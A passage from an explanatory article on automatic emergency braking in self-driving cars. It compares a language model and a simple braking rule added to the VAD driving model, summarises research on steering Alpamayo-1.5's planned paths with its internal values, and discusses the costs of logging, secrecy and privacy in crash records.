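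Even 72.9 percent is too low for a system that could brake on its own. About a third of the clips required emergency braking. In the rest, the model braked wrongly roughly 14 percent of the time, down from 22 percent without any text. The rate would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, because some of the clips that didn't require braking were still dangerous enough to justify a warning. But almost every scene a car encounters is harmless, so even a lower rate could cause many unnecessary stops.

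### Why the rule and the model did better together

Zhang and colleagues also added the rule and the language model to VAD, an existing driving model, in a simulator. They counted collisions per 100 scenarios:

| Added to VAD | Collisions per 100 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Neither | 70.19 |
| Rule | 56.43 |
| Language model | 53.42 |
| Both | 50.86 |

The rule and the language model each cover a weakness of the other. The language model ran only once every 2.5 seconds, but the rule could brake between runs. The rule depends on what the driving model has detected, while the language model can use indirect signs of a pedestrian who is still hidden, such as the brake lights of a car in the next lane. The language model can also recognise that a face on the side of a bus is an advertisement.

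But the two parts mostly prevented the same collisions. Without this overlap, the collision rate with both would have fallen to about 40. Adding the language model to the rule prevented between five and six more collisions per 100 scenarios. VAD also drove poorly to begin with, completing only 10 percent of the scenarios with or without the two parts.

An in-car computer would probably lose some of this benefit. It takes 4.86 seconds to run the full version, so it could not produce a result every 2.5 seconds. When Zhang and colleagues ran the model every five seconds, the collision rate was 54.23, only about two below the rate with the rule alone.

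### Keeping the explanation out of the way

A carmaker can avoid most of the delay by generating the explanation after the car has braked. The detector and a simple rule apply the brakes, and the software produces a heat map or a sentence once the car has stopped and the driver has time to look at it. But an explanation that comes after the stop is too late to correct a mistake, and the car has to store the images until the explanation is ready. Also, if the detector misses a pedestrian and the car neither brakes nor crashes, the software has no event to explain.

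Another approach is to log the detector's scores and other internal values and analyse them later in a laboratory. The values already exist, so saving them hardly slows the car, and engineers in the laboratory have time to run the detector thousands of times on each image. The driver gets no explanation unless the carmaker passes one on, and engineers cannot recover values the car did not log.

The third approach is to put a readable rule around an opaque network. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can help. In simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, 58.1 percent of the paths planned by NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 ran into the obstacle. A simple program could tell almost perfectly from the network's internal values whether an obstacle was there, but the planned path depended mainly on how fast the car had been going. The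 model's written reasons also had little influence on the path. When the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways, the share of written reasons that called for a stop rose from 10 to 99 percent, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 m.

Alpamayo-1.5 produces a path by refining a rough one in many small steps. At each step, Cercola and colleagues nudged the path away from an obstacle, without retraining the model. When they used the obstacle's exact position, the share of paths that ran into it fell to 14.5 percent. In 24 simulated drives in which the car had to brake for a stopped vehicle, it hit the vehicle 13 times without the nudges and never with them.

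The exact position is not available in a real car, so the researchers also estimated it from the network's internal values. Using this estimate reduced bad paths from 65.0 to 11.7 percent at places the estimator had not been trained on, compared with 6.0 percent using the exact position. The planned paths were no shorter on clear roads. Here, examining the network's internal values led directly to better braking.

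This design can be only partly explained, because an engineer can read the rule but not the estimate it depends on. Cercola and colleagues say that triggering the rule reliably in unfamiliar surroundings is still unsolved. A rule that overrides the network could also stop the car for a harmless object, so it would need its own tests for ghost braking.

### What disclosure costs

Sharing an explanation or a log outside the company has drawbacks even if producing it does not slow the car. Carmakers have a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a detector's learned numbers and training images are expensive to produce and a competitor could copy them. A competitor who could send the detector unlimited images could also train a similar one on its outputs, without access to the learned numbers. In 2025 Tesla asked a federal court to keep certain crash details from the Washington Post, arguing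 that rivals could use them to judge each version of its software.

This is a good argument against publishing the whole detector, but a much weaker one against showing the record of one collision to an investigator who has to keep it confidential. Nobody could rebuild the network from a few seconds of boxes and scores. Track tests like AAA's do not need access to the network. Tesla's objection is the least convincing from the public's point of view, because a buyer or a regulator would want to know which software version crashes more often.

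The record takes little storage if it leaves out the video. Suppose a carmaker has a million cars on the road, and each brakes automatically twice a year. At 144 kilobytes for 20 seconds of boxes and scores, a year of events would take 288 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Uncompressed video of the same events would take 7.2 million gigabytes. A carmaker could keep video only for collisions and for stops that a driver reports as false.

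Privacy is a more serious objection, because the people in the video have not agreed to be filmed. Reuters reported in 2023 that Tesla employees had shared private recordings from customers' cars with one another. Blurring faces would protect passers-by but could spoil the evidence, because detectors seem to rely mostly on the upper body and might score a blurred pedestrian differently. Carmakers could instead encrypt the original images so that only an investigator with legal authority could open them, and give the driver a record without pictures. Even that record would show where the car was and when, so the driver should decide who else receives it unless a court orders its release.
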